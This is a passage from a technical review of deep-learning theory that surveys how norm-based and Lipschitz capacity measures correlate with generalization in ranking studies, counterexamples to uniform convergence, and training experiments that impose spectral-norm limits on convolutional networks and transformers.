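Both experiments make generalization worse by forcing the network to memorize, so the measures evidently detect memorization. Distinguishing between networks trained on the same clean data is a harder test, and the same paper reports an early failure. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST. A network with 32 hidden units already fitted the training data, and test error continued to fall as they added more units. The measures also fell up to 128 units. Beyond that, the absolute-weight path norm and the product of Frobenius norms increased, and beyond 512 the spectral norms increased somewhat. Only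 the squared-weight path norm remained consistent with test error, but its capacity bound contains the width as a separate factor, and the bound no longer matches test error when that factor is included.

### Ranking 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 measures on far more networks. They picked three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations, stopping when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, and discarded the few networks that never reached it. Without a common stopping point, the training loss could predict much of the generalization gap.

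Their main statistic is Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose three networks have generalization gaps of 10, 12 and 15 points and norms of 4, 9 and 7. The norm orders two of the three pairs the same way as the gap and one pair the opposite way, so $\tau=(2-1)/3=1/3$. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed ranking gives $-1$, and random guessing gives about 0 on average.

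One setting can dominate this number. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on depth, with ties broken at random, would reach $\tau=0.362$. They therefore also compute $\tau$ within groups of three networks that differ in a single setting, average over all groups for that setting, and then average over the seven settings. The result, which they call $\Psi$, is 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

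| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | When only depth changes | When only dropout changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Frobenius distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
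| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The spectral bound, similar to the one by Bartlett and colleagues, ranked networks in roughly the reverse order of how well they generalized. Its $\tau$ was −0.54, which means that, if there were no ties, it ordered only 23% of pairs correctly. The correlation was negative for each of the seven settings. It was worst for depth, where the bound did no better than the number of weights. Deeper networks in this collection generalized better, but both the bound and the weight count increased with depth. Using zero instead of the initial weights as the reference matrices helped a little, but the correlation stayed negative.

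More dropout usually narrows the generalization gap, but here it also went with larger weights, so measures of weight size wrongly predicted a wider gap.

The path norm did best among the norms, with 69% of pairs in the right order. But its $\tau$ of 0.37 is barely above that of the depth-only measure, and much of its success comes from depth. Its average correlation over the six settings other than depth is 0.21, and its correlation for changes in the learning rate is only 0.05.

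According to Gonon and colleagues, the formula in this study gives the path norm with squared weights. As explained earlier, wide networks can fit anything even when that version of the norm is limited. So the norm that ranked these networks best lacks the width-independent guarantee.

Sharpness, the best measure in the table, measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. It is more closely related to the PAC-Bayesian bounds than to the norms. For comparison, a ranking by the true gap plus random noise of 0.02 has a $\tau$ of 0.71 and a $\Psi$ of 0.49.

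Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with consistent results across more than 10,000 networks in total. They also calculated how much information each measure gives about the gap once one or two settings are known, ignoring the direction of the relationship. The spectral bound beat the other norms by this criterion. A measure that reliably falls as the gap grows is a decent predictor of the gap if its sign is reversed, but reversing it would contradict the theory behind the measure, in which larger norms mean more capacity.

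### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalization should work under every change it is supposed to cover. They therefore look at the worst case rather than the average, which can hide complete failures.

The study compares two sets of training settings that differ in one respect, such as two layers instead of three. Ten runs of each give 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalization gaps differ more. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all such comparisons. The study tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with about 1.6 million rankings in total.

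Every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong 100% of the time. When only depth changed on CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than a coin flip even on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well there. The two collections of networks differ in their settings, including dropout, which most of the earlier networks used and these did not, so a good correlation in one collection may not carry over to another.

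Some of the earlier pattern persisted, with the path norm doing well on average and the spectral measures doing poorly. Norm-based measures handled changes in the learning rate better than the other measures. Most measures also correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the product of Frobenius norms sometimes grew with the training set, mainly in small networks such as those with two layers of width 8.

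Width was hard to test because the networks were all so large that extra width hardly affected generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization gap was within the noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons for width. A study that keeps the noisy comparisons scores measures partly on how well they predict random variation.

### Changing only the optimizer

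Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, look for small changes to training that barely affect the test error, then check whether a capacity measure also stays almost the same. Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
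| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near $10^5$ and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | around 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Adam is a common optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Dividing the path norm by the margin didn't remove the differences. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all the training data, drifting slowly down under SGD and up under Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. When Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the direction of the path norm's change.

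This last result weakens the evidence from random labels, which had looked the strongest. Bartlett and colleagues kept the optimizer and learning rate fixed, and the agreement they found may depend on that choice.

Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression. Suppose training picks the exact fit with the smallest $p$-norm, and we then measure its 1-norm. As the training set grows, the 1-norm keeps changing in one direction for $p$ between 1.5 and 2, but levels off for $p$ between 1 and 1.5. The measure is the same in both cases, and only the value of $p$, which determines the fit that training picks, differs. The optimizer and learning rate may similarly affect which solution training picks in deep networks, though for ResNet-50 that remains an analogy.

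PAC-Bayesian measures have a different weakness. One, which Zhang and Louis describe as among the most reliable, was much less sensitive to the optimizer but took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is by far the hardest of the three.

### Bounds that grow with more data

All the bounds in the earlier sections have norms of the trained network in the numerator and a power of the number of examples $n$, usually $\sqrt n$, in the denominator. The norms can also change with $n$, so more data does not guarantee a smaller bound.

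Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether norm measures track generalization on MNIST. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 by SGD with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Fixing the margin rules out the trivial growth in norms that comes from longer training.

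| Quantity | Growth with $n$ | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance from the initial weights | at least $n^{0.4}$ | grows by a factor of 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | grows by a factor of 10 |
| Bounds of Bartlett and of Neyshabur, with their colleagues | at least $n^{0.68}$ | grow by a factor of 4.8 |

The product of spectral norms alone more than cancels the division by $\sqrt n$, whereas a bound that only counts weights would have shrunk by a factor of about 3.2.

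Nagarajan and Kolter also tried to stop the bounds from growing with $n$. Choosing a larger margin didn't work. They then considered measuring distances from the centre of the region that training reaches, instead of from the initial weights. But that region expands too, since networks trained from the same starting point on two different samples ended up farther apart as $n$ grew.

The bounds don't always grow. They behaved better with larger batches, and Dziugaite and colleagues found that they moved in the right direction in most comparisons. The failures in those comparisons came mostly from shallow, narrow networks, but Nagarajan and Kolter's network was neither shallow nor narrow. There is no simple rule yet for predicting when the bounds will grow.

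### An example where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the proof method behind most capacity bounds in this field. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for all networks in a class at once. The usual response to a loose bound is to shrink the class, but Nagarajan and Kolter construct an example in which even the smallest possible class, containing only the classifiers that training produces, gives a useless bound.

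The classifier is linear, and each input has two parts. The short part $x_1=2yu$ contains the label $y=\pm1$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The long part $x_2$ is pure Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, with squared length about 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step on each example produces the weights

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_i y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier's output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the answer is correct. The short part always contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to this product. On a new example, the noise is nearly orthogonal to $w_2$ and contributes about $\pm0.5$ for $D=4{,}096\,n$, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which adds 32 for a total of about 36.

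If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the labels, the output becomes $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But this flipped dataset is just as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every classifier. At most another fraction $\delta$ have an excluded flipped version, so if $\delta\le1/4$, at least half of all samples remain together with their flipped versions. For almost any of these, the classifier trained on the original sample has a test error of at most some small $\varepsilon$ and an error of 1 on the flipped sample. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

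The example also reproduces the growth of the norms. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36. Substituting these into the standard norm bound for linear classifiers gives

$$\frac{2\cdot6\sqrt n\cdot5.7}{36\sqrt n}\approx1.9$$

for every $n$. More data never makes it useful.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, even with 60,000 points, although the dataset has the same distribution as the original data. They conjecture that SGD on deep networks generally finds boundaries that are simple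 on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers bounds on the difference between training and test error in both directions, and might not apply to a truly one-sided bound. On the flipped dataset, the error is far above the test error, but a guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, low training error with high test error. They reply that existing techniques bound both directions, and that even PAC-Bayesian bounds, usually stated in one direction, become nearly useless in their examples.

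They also don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this caveat. The exception is substantial because weight decay is common in practice.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, offer a way around the result. They bound the error of a surrogate classifier that stays close to the trained one but belongs to a class where uniform convergence works. The surrogate may fit the training data less well. In the linear example, one could form the surrogate by deleting $w_2$. The remaining classifier has few parameters and provably generalizes, and a separate calculation shows that the noise in $w_2$ rarely changes the prediction on new data.

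So part of a proof can still rely on uniform convergence. This doesn't fix the bounds that use the norms of the trained weights, because those norms include the noise. Applying the idea to a real network would require knowing which part of its weights is noise, and nobody has identified that part.

Opinions of the result have varied widely. One of the three reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper disputes the claim in the paper's title, while a later forum essay is titled *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*. The theorem supports neither reaction, because it is correct about two-sided bounds in its examples but doesn't show that ordinary trained networks are like those examples.

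### Double descent with norms on the axis

If the number of weights is a poor measure of capacity, using a norm instead might resolve some puzzles about large models. The natural candidate is double descent, in which test error peaks near the size at which a model can just fit its training data.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, work this out for linear regression and for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks that train only the last layer. The main effect is already visible in linear regression with $d>n$ independent inputs of equal variance. Among all exact fits, take the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. If the labels contain noise of variance $s^2$, the noise adds approximately

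$$\frac{s^2n}{d-n}$$

to the squared norm of the weights, and the same amount to the test error. At $d=1.1n$ this is $10s^2$, at $d=2n$ it is $s^2$, and at $d=11n$ only $0.1s^2$. Beyond the peak, more parameters mean a smaller norm, and the smaller norm goes with a lower test error.

Wang and colleagues find that in random-feature models with more features than examples, test error rises almost linearly with the norm when there is little regularization. With fewer features than examples, they find the classical U-shaped curve. Double descent therefore disappears when test error is plotted against the norm. These results are consistent with the earlier measurements in real networks, where Lipschitz bounds peaked near the same network size as the test loss.

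The norm still doesn't determine the test error. Two models on opposite sides of the transition can have the same norm, and the one with more features than examples then has the lower error. Predicting the error from the norm therefore also requires counting parameters to find out which side a model is on.

Scaling laws, which describe how error falls as models and datasets grow, also become more complicated when capacity is measured by a norm. Wang and colleagues write the test error as $C\,n^{-a}N^b$, where $N$ is the norm-based capacity. The exponent $b$ can be positive or negative, so a larger norm can go with higher or lower error. They say they don't claim that the Euclidean norm is the best measure of capacity. Their models also use features fixed in advance, so the result doesn't directly apply to deep networks that learn their features.

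### The size of the bounds

Gonon and colleagues were the first to compute a path-norm bound for a network of practical size, ResNet18 on ImageNet. The bound was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the generalization gap they observed. If the path norm stayed the same, closing that distance with data alone would take about $10^{60}$ times as many images. Setting many of the weights to zero lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude, which still left it at least 17 orders of magnitude above the gap.

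Bounds below 1 exist, but they come from different methods. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one by numerically optimizing the noise in a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a noisy version of the network. Zhang and Louis evaluated another, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. It stayed close to the actual test error and correctly ordered MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. But they compute it from a Gaussian process, a simplified model of a very wide network, without using the trained weights, so it can't reflect the choice of optimizer or the features that a network learns.

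According to Zhang and Louis, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) shows that no generalization bound can be uniformly tight for models with many more parameters than training examples. A bound could still be tight for particular data and a particular training method.

There is little numerical evidence for transformers. The comparison by Sakai and Imaizumi on small BERT models, mentioned earlier, uses stand-ins for the leading factors rather than the full bounds, and does not test them against generalization gaps. The models date from 2019 and are tiny by 2026 standards. The comparison is good evidence that the newer formula scales better, but it provides no evidence that the formula ranks language models correctly.

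Li and Xu report a more direct improvement for fully connected networks and ResNets. Their measure, the effective dimension of the features, fell as the networks grew. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank close to zero. They describe their guarantees as orders of magnitude tighter than norm-based ones, though the earlier caveat about computing them from training features alone still applies.

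### Norms as a cause

Even a robust correlation between norms and generalization could arise because both depend on the data. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the smallest weight vector $w$ with a margin of at least 1 on every training example. If the classes are far apart, a short $w$ can achieve this margin, and the classifier also generalizes well. The norm of $w$ therefore gives a valid bound on the generalization error, and often a good prediction of it.

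Multiplying $w$ by ten after training changes no classifications, so the norm grows tenfold while the error stays the same. The trained norm reflected how well separated the data were. A norm-based bound can therefore be correct and useful for prediction even if adjusting the norm would not improve the classifier.

Dividing by the margin fixes this example, but not every case. Zhang and Louis prove that for scale-invariant networks, whose output doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably varying weight decay can exactly match training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but their weights can differ in size by orders of magnitude, and so can any measure that depends on that size. The margin depends only on the function, so it is the same in both runs and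 dividing by it can't correct for the difference.

Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to causation by holding training settings fixed, but their test assumes that these settings influence the generalization gap only through some complexity measure. It also fixes at most two of the seven settings at a time, so the others can still produce a spurious link between a measure and the gap.

A more direct approach is to add the measure to the training loss as a penalty and see whether generalization improves. Jiang and colleagues warn that a negative result would be hard to interpret. The penalty might make the network harder to train, or SGD might already keep the measure small without it. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because a penalty on one norm usually changes many other properties of the network.

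## Training experiments that limit the upper bound

Correlation studies compare the norms that ordinary training produces. The experiments below limit the norms in advance and then measure accuracy. If a network predicts just as well under a tight limit, the large norms of ordinary training were not necessary for its accuracy. If it predicts better, the limit is a plausible cause of the improvement.

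Limiting the upper bound is also useful outside generalization theory. Moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2Kr$, so a prediction with margin $\gamma$ can't change within a distance of $\gamma/(\sqrt2K)$. This still holds if $K$ is replaced by an upper bound. With a margin of 1.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.78 for a bound of 1 and 0.00078 for a bound of 1,000. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a decade of networks designed around this guarantee.

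### How training can tighten a loose bound

Ordinary training does not penalize a loose upper bound. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function but give different bounds. In an earlier example, one linear layer stretched a coordinate tenfold and the next undid it, so the product bound was 10 and $K$ was 1. Replacing both layers with the identity lowers the bound to 1 without changing the function, and a penalty on the product would favor this replacement.

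Kuang and colleagues prove that for linear layers whose product is the identity, minimizing the product bound always makes it exact. They argue, without proof, that minimization should also tighten the bound for networks with activations, because a large network usually has some direction in which the bound falls while the function hardly changes. They also cite an experiment by Leino and colleagues in which a product bound became tight when training pushed it down.

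With ReLU layers, training cannot always bring the upper bound down to the true Lipschitz constant $K$. For example, the absolute value $|x|$ has $K=1$. In a two-layer ReLU network with one input, a unit with incoming weight $w_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$ changes the slope by at most $|a_jw_j|$ at the point where it switches on. The slope of $|x|$ jumps by 2 at zero, so $\sum_j|a_jw_j|\ge2$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two layers' norms is at least 2, however the network is trained.

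### Penalties, division and built-in limits

A penalty adds a term to the training loss. Let $s_1$ be the largest singular value of $W$, with singular vectors $u$ and $v$. Penalizing $s_1^2$ gives the update

$$W\leftarrow W-\lambda\,s_1\,uv^\top,$$

which multiplies the largest singular value by $1-\lambda$ and leaves the others alone. With $\lambda=0.1$, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 becomes one with entries 3 and 3.6. Ordinary weight decay would shrink both.

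Cisse and colleagues instead train Parseval networks with a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which pushes every singular value of $W$ towards 1. Brau and colleagues show that with the right step size, each gradient step on this penalty changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three.

A penalty competes with the training loss, so it can't guarantee a particular limit. Dividing by the spectral norm can. After each training step, one sets

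$$W\leftarrow c\,\frac{W}{\|W\|_2},$$

and the layer's Lipschitz constant is then $c$, as accurately as power iteration can find the norm. In the original version of this spectral normalization, by Miyato and colleagues, the division is part of the network and training differentiates through it.

Dividing a weight matrix by a constant to lower its largest singular value to a cap $c$ also shrinks all its other singular values. With $c=3.5$, singular values of 3 and 4 become 2.63 and 3.5. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) propose spectral capping in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. This method replaces each singular value $s$ with $\min(s,c)$, which gives 3 and 3.5. They approximate it with odd polynomials such as $W-\alpha WW^\top W$, which act on each singular value separately and avoid a full singular value decomposition.

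The optimizer also affects how well weight decay limits the norm. Muon, a recent optimizer, sets all the nonzero singular values of an update to 1, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the spectral norm by at most $\eta$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, a step takes a norm of $w$ to at most $(1-\lambda\eta)w+\eta$. Once the norm is at or below $1/\lambda$, it stays there, so weight decay with $\lambda=0.1$ imposes a hard limit of 10. Adam's updates don't have a fixed spectral norm.

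The last approach is to build layers that are 1-Lipschitz whatever their weights are. In a convex potential layer (CPL), the hidden vector $z$ becomes

$$z-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\sigma(W^\top z+b).$$

On a linear region the Jacobian is $I-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}WDW^\top$, where $D$ marks the active units. The eigenvalues of $WDW^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the symmetric Jacobian lie between $-1$ and 1. With one input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $z-2\sigma(z)=-|z|$, so it represents the absolute value, up to sign, with a constant of exactly 1. The plain two-layer ReLU network couldn't do this.

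Other designs make the weight matrix itself orthogonal. The Cayley transform, for instance, turns any square matrix $\theta$ into the orthogonal matrix $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ with $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, so $\theta$ can be trained without constraints while the layer stays 1-Lipschitz.

### How much a residual network can give up

In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) asked how small the norms can get before test error rises. They first extended the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues to convolutions and skip connections. That bound depends on each layer's Lipschitz constant and on the distance, in a $(2,1)$ norm, between the layer's weights and their initial values, so they limited both during training.

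The experiments used SGD to train a ResNet18 on three image datasets. After every 15th step, each layer's weights were moved back towards the nearest values that satisfied both limits, by projecting onto one constraint and then the other. The table compares unconstrained training with the tightest limits that did not increase test error. Layer constants and distances are medians over the layers.

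| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer Lipschitz constant | 1.63 → 0.80 | 2.17 → 0.80 | 3.05 → 0.80 |
| Distance from initial weights | 60 → 50 | 129 → 70 | 287 → 130 |
| Training error | 0% → 6% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 41% |
| Test error | 24% → 21% | 54% → 52% | 62% → 62% |
| Capacity bound | $1.0\cdot10^{10}$ → $1.8\cdot10^8$ | $1.7\cdot10^{11}$ → $2.6\cdot10^8$ | $4.5\cdot10^{13}$ → $8.9\cdot10^8$ |

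Limiting the upper bound during training reduced the capacity bound, which already divides by the margin, by a factor of 56 on CIFAR-10 and about 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet. It also reduced the difference between the datasets from a factor of 4,500 to a factor of 5. So most of the extra norm that harder tasks seemed to need was unnecessary. A second bound, which depends mostly on the number of weights, fell only from 880 to 780 on CIFAR-10.

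This is good evidence that ordinary training produces larger norms than the task requires, but much weaker evidence that smaller norms improve generalization. The generalization gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 54 to 16 percentage points, almost entirely because the constrained network no longer fit its training data. Test error fell by at most three points. Graf and colleagues also used the test images to choose the limits, which they defend as legitimate for an exploratory question.

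Beyond these limits, test error rose, and it rose faster on the harder datasets. The networks also had no batch normalization, and removing it noticeably increased test error even before any limit was applied. A layer constant of 0.8 doesn't make the whole network 1-Lipschitz, because a residual block with two such layers and an identity shortcut has a bound of $1+0.8^2=1.64$, and the bounds of successive blocks multiply.

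### The effect of regularizers on the exact constant

Limiting an upper bound on $K$ need not lower $K$ itself, because the bound is usually larger than $K$. Jordan and Dimakis could check this directly with their LipMIP solver, which computes exact values for small networks. They trained networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units on 256 synthetic points, and computed $K_\infty$ over the unit square every 25 epochs for 1,000 epochs.

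The constant grew during training under every method tested. It ended up larger with an L2 penalty on the weights than with no regularization. Adversarial training kept it lowest. The version tested shifts each coordinate of every training point by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss, and trains the network only on the shifted points.

An L2 penalty limits the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, as shown earlier, so here a regularizer that acts on an upper bound was associated with a larger true constant. Jordan and Dimakis call the result surprising and don't explain it. Adversarial training may have done better because it penalizes large changes in the output near the training points, which is much closer to what $K$ measures. But the experiment used one architecture and one small dataset, with penalties chosen to be weak enough to leave training accuracy intact. The result refutes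 the idea that weight decay always lowers the Lipschitz constant, but it is little evidence of what weight decay usually does in large networks.

### The product bound with sines and cosines

Kuang and colleagues tested whether a crude bound is good enough when the architecture and the training both help tighten it. Their activation replaces each number $v$ by the pair $(\cos v,\sin v)$. The derivative of this pair, $(-\sin v,\cos v)$, has length 1 for every $v$, so no unit can be dead.

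The pair also removes the need for biases, which were one reason why bounds based only on weights are loose. Two sine units with different biases satisfy

$$w_1\sin(x+b_1)+w_2\sin(x+b_2)=A\cos x+B\sin x,$$

where $A=w_1\sin b_1+w_2\sin b_2$ and $B=w_1\cos b_1+w_2\cos b_2$. If the two waves cancel, $A$ and $B$ are both zero, and the product bound is zero as well. In the full version each unit also has a trainable scale, which changes the function but not the bound.

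One method adds $\mu$ times the product bound to the training loss and periodically multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the desired limit. This strengthens the penalty while the bound is above the limit and weakens it when the bound is below.

The first task was to classify MNIST digits under ten limits between 10 and 100. The comparison included four kinds of layer with built-in limits. Sandwich layers parameterize the weights for which LipSDP proves a given bound. CPL is the layer described above, SLL generalizes it with a separate factor for each unit, and AOL rescales the columns of the weight matrix. The table gives the training cross-entropy at four of the limits.

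| Limit | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | Product bound, ReLU | Product bound, sine–cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\cdot10^{-4}$ | $1.7\cdot10^{-2}$ | $3.1\cdot10^{-4}$ | $4.0\cdot10^{-4}$ | $3.3\cdot10^{-3}$ | $5.5\cdot10^{-4}$ |
| 16.7 | $4.2\cdot10^{-5}$ | $4.6\cdot10^{-3}$ | $3.2\cdot10^{-5}$ | $4.8\cdot10^{-5}$ | $3.2\cdot10^{-4}$ | $3.7\cdot10^{-5}$ |
| 27.8 | $4.9\cdot10^{-6}$ | $8.0\cdot10^{-4}$ | $1.0\cdot10^{-5}$ | $1.2\cdot10^{-5}$ | $2.0\cdot10^{-5}$ | $1.7\cdot10^{-6}$ |
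| 100 | $2.1\cdot10^{-8}$ | $5.5\cdot10^{-6}$ | $2.9\cdot10^{-7}$ | $2.4\cdot10^{-6}$ | $1.5\cdot10^{-8}$ | $8.4\cdot10^{-9}$ |

The sine–cosine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits. CPL had the lowest at the other three, which were the tightest, and at a limit of 10 Sandwich and SLL also had lower losses than the sine–cosine network. The ReLU column separates the effect of training from that of the activation. At the three loosest limits, a ReLU network trained with the plain product bound had a lower loss than all four built-in designs. The sine–cosine activation lowered the loss further at every limit. The ReLU network's loss was 6 times that of the sine–cosine network at a limit of 10, 12 times at 27.8 and 1.8 times at 100.

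Test accuracy varied little, from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and limits, so the experiment compares how well the methods optimize under a constraint rather than how well they generalize.

The networks differed more clearly on the second task, in which an autoencoder compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The best linear method, principal component analysis (PCA), is a projection with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so Kuang and colleagues required every network's constant to be at most 1, measured in a distance that the network could learn. The sine–cosine network's squared error was 23% below PCA's with 32 numbers per image, and 12 to 24% below across all five sizes tested. The other networks, including ones with MaxMin units, roughly matched PCA or did worse.

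### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues first compared methods on small networks, in more than 2,000 training runs. With either weight decay or spectral normalization, networks trained with Muon reached a given loss with a lower bound than those trained with AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of a conventionally trained one with a bound of 7,619. The network with the lower bound also kept more of its accuracy when the researchers perturbed images to mislead it. Like their bound for attention mentioned earlier, these bounds use root-mean-square (RMS) distances, so they aren't directly comparable with Euclidean ones.

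A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz bound, so the researchers removed the normalization layers and scaled the attention scores by $1/h$ instead of $1/\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the dimension of the vectors that attention compares. They also replaced the skip connection, which adds a block's output to its input, with a weighted average. In a network with $N$ layers, the block's output gets weight $1/N$ and its input gets $1 - 1/N$. If every block has Lipschitz constant at most 1, so does the whole stack, whereas with ordinary skip connections the bound would double at each layer.

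On a small Shakespeare dataset, a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, but that baseline used a different optimizer, and Newhouse and colleagues say it may not be carefully tuned. On internet text, with 145 million weights and a carefully optimized baseline, the trade-off was much harsher:

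| Limit on each matrix | Bound for the whole model | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | infinite | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to be a useful guarantee. It grows this large because a fully connected block with two matrices of norm 16 can have a Lipschitz constant of about 227, compared with 0.89 at norm 1, and because the bound for attention also increases with the size of its inputs. The small activations suggest that the model operates far from this worst case, but they were measured on a single batch of text and don't bound $K$.

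### Norm limits in larger language models

Later work applies the same kind of limit to larger models, but for a different purpose. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) fixed the spectral norm of every hidden weight matrix throughout training. They did this using the division above and update directions that keep the norm nearly constant. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights, and a 200-layer model.

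All three reached a lower loss than with AdamW or Muon. The 1.7-billion-weight model matched AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps but only about 8% less time, because each step takes longer. In the cleanest comparison, adding only the division to Muon raised average accuracy on eight language tests from 55.3% to 56.2% and made each step take 1% longer.

Limiting each matrix's norm therefore doesn't have to hurt a language model, and here it helped. But these models keep their normalization layers, and Xie and colleagues report no Lipschitz bound for a whole model. The benefit may also have little to do with capacity. Fixing a matrix's norm fixes the relative size of each update, which makes training more stable. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) mentions a similar earlier finding that, in networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, weight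 decay controls the relative step size instead of acting as a direct regularizer. *Muown* (2026) examines models with 500 million weights and finds that spectral norms drift upwards under Muon together with the largest row norm. Freezing the row norms at their initial values was enough to prevent training from diverging at a high learning rate.

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guarantees against input changes as large as those of convolutional networks.

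### The cost of a tight limit

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't do everything an unrestricted one can. The 145-million-weight transformer lost almost half its accuracy at a bound of 10, and the test error of Graf and colleagues' networks rose once they tightened the limits far enough.

For classification, however, a limit on $K$ alone doesn't reduce accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues, citing Béthune and colleagues, note that dividing all the scores by $K$ makes any classifier 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. But the usual loss, cross-entropy, rewards large score differences. Suppose two inputs from different classes are a distance of 1 apart and $K=1$. The best symmetric solution classifies both correctly with a margin of about 0.71 each. This corresponds to a probability of only 67%, so the average cross-entropy can't fall below 0.40. Training then strongly favors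 enlarging these margins, perhaps at the expense of other examples. Brau and colleagues describe losses with an adjustable scale that avoid this problem.

A limit restricts the margin relative to $K$, and therefore the guaranteed distance. This restriction comes from the data, and no architecture can remove it. Fitting noisy labels with a small $K$ also takes many more weights, according to the law of robustness.

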